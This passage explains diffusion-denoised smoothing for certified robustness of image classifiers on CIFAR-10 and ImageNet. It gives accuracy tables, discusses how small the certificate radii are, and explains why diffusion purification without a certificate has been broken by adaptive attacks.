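Carlini and colleagues measured both parts separately. To test the denoiser, they kept the classifier fixed and compared diffusion models trained on different ranges of noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the classifier was right on 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and on 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range. With σ = 1, it was right on only 44.8%, even with the full-range denoiser. So although more noise gives a larger radius for the same p, it also makes the image harder to recover.

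To test the shift, they kept the denoiser fixed and changed the classifier. An ordinary WideResNet is 95.2% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning it on denoised images, which trains it directly on the shifted distribution, added about 8 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5. A vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of images handled the shift better before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved it less.

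| Classifier behind the same denoiser | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Later work has continued on the second part, robustness to distribution shift. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) treats the difference between clean and denoised images as a covariate shift and aims to make the classifier robust to it.

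The generative part differs from the one in the 2021 reduction because a denoiser has to recover a particular image, not just produce a realistic one. A denoiser that ignored its input and returned a random sample from D would cause no distribution shift, but its output would usually show the wrong object, like the replaced road picture in the self-driving example. When Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model through all its usual steps, with fresh noise at each one, the images were sharp and realistic but sometimes showed something else. A single step gave blurry but more faithful images, and the classifier did better on them. It did better still with a sampler that takes several steps without adding fresh noise. For the WideResNet with σ = 1, this sampler raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per image instead of once.

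### How far do the certificates reach?

A radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each to change by 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. The usual benchmark lets an attacker shift every value by 8 steps, which moves the image by 1.74. Even at radius 1, the best certified accuracy in the table is 36.4%. An ImageNet photograph at the resolution of these experiments has about 150,000 colour values, so a radius of 0.5 covers an even change of only a third of a step. The same radius also covers larger changes to fewer values, such as a change of half the full range in a single value.

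Certified accuracy is also lower than accuracy under attack. At a distance of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network of Wang and colleagues correctly classifies 84.9% of images under a standard set of attacks, while the best certified accuracy in the table is 65.5%. Part of the gap may come from attacks nobody has found, and part from robustness that the certificate misses because it is calculated for the worst-case f. Certificates are also slow to compute. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes.

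Smoothing and training on generated images both still require choosing a perturbation set, which the quantum protocol does not. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, can change many colour values enough to put the picture far outside a radius of 0.5.

### Purification without a certificate

Diffusion purification uses the same components, but without the guarantee. It adds noise to a possibly altered image, runs the diffusion model to remove both the noise and any adversarial changes, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It doesn't require counting votes over thousands of copies or retraining the classifier. Early results looked promising against AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the RobustBench figures.

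These results were hard to interpret, however, because purification is random, and Wang and colleagues describe AutoAttack as reliable for deterministic defences such as adversarial training. Many attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error. A random defence gives a different gradient each time, so an attack can fail because it followed a poor gradient rather than because the classifier is robust. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that random preprocessing and other test-time defences share weaknesses. Some may be vulnerable to adversarial examples made for a different model, or to attacks on the intermediate stages of purification. Purification also requires at least several tens of times as much computation per input.

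Gowal and colleagues report that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, broke two older methods of the same kind. One of them, Defense-GAN, used a GAN's model of ordinary images to clean up inputs before classification. An adversary who knows the generative model can look for changes that survive the cleaning, or that lead it to produce a realistic image of the wrong class. A purifier that works on randomly corrupted images can therefore still fail against changes chosen by an adversary. Smoothing avoids this problem because its theorem covers every change within the radius, whatever the adversary knows about the denoiser.
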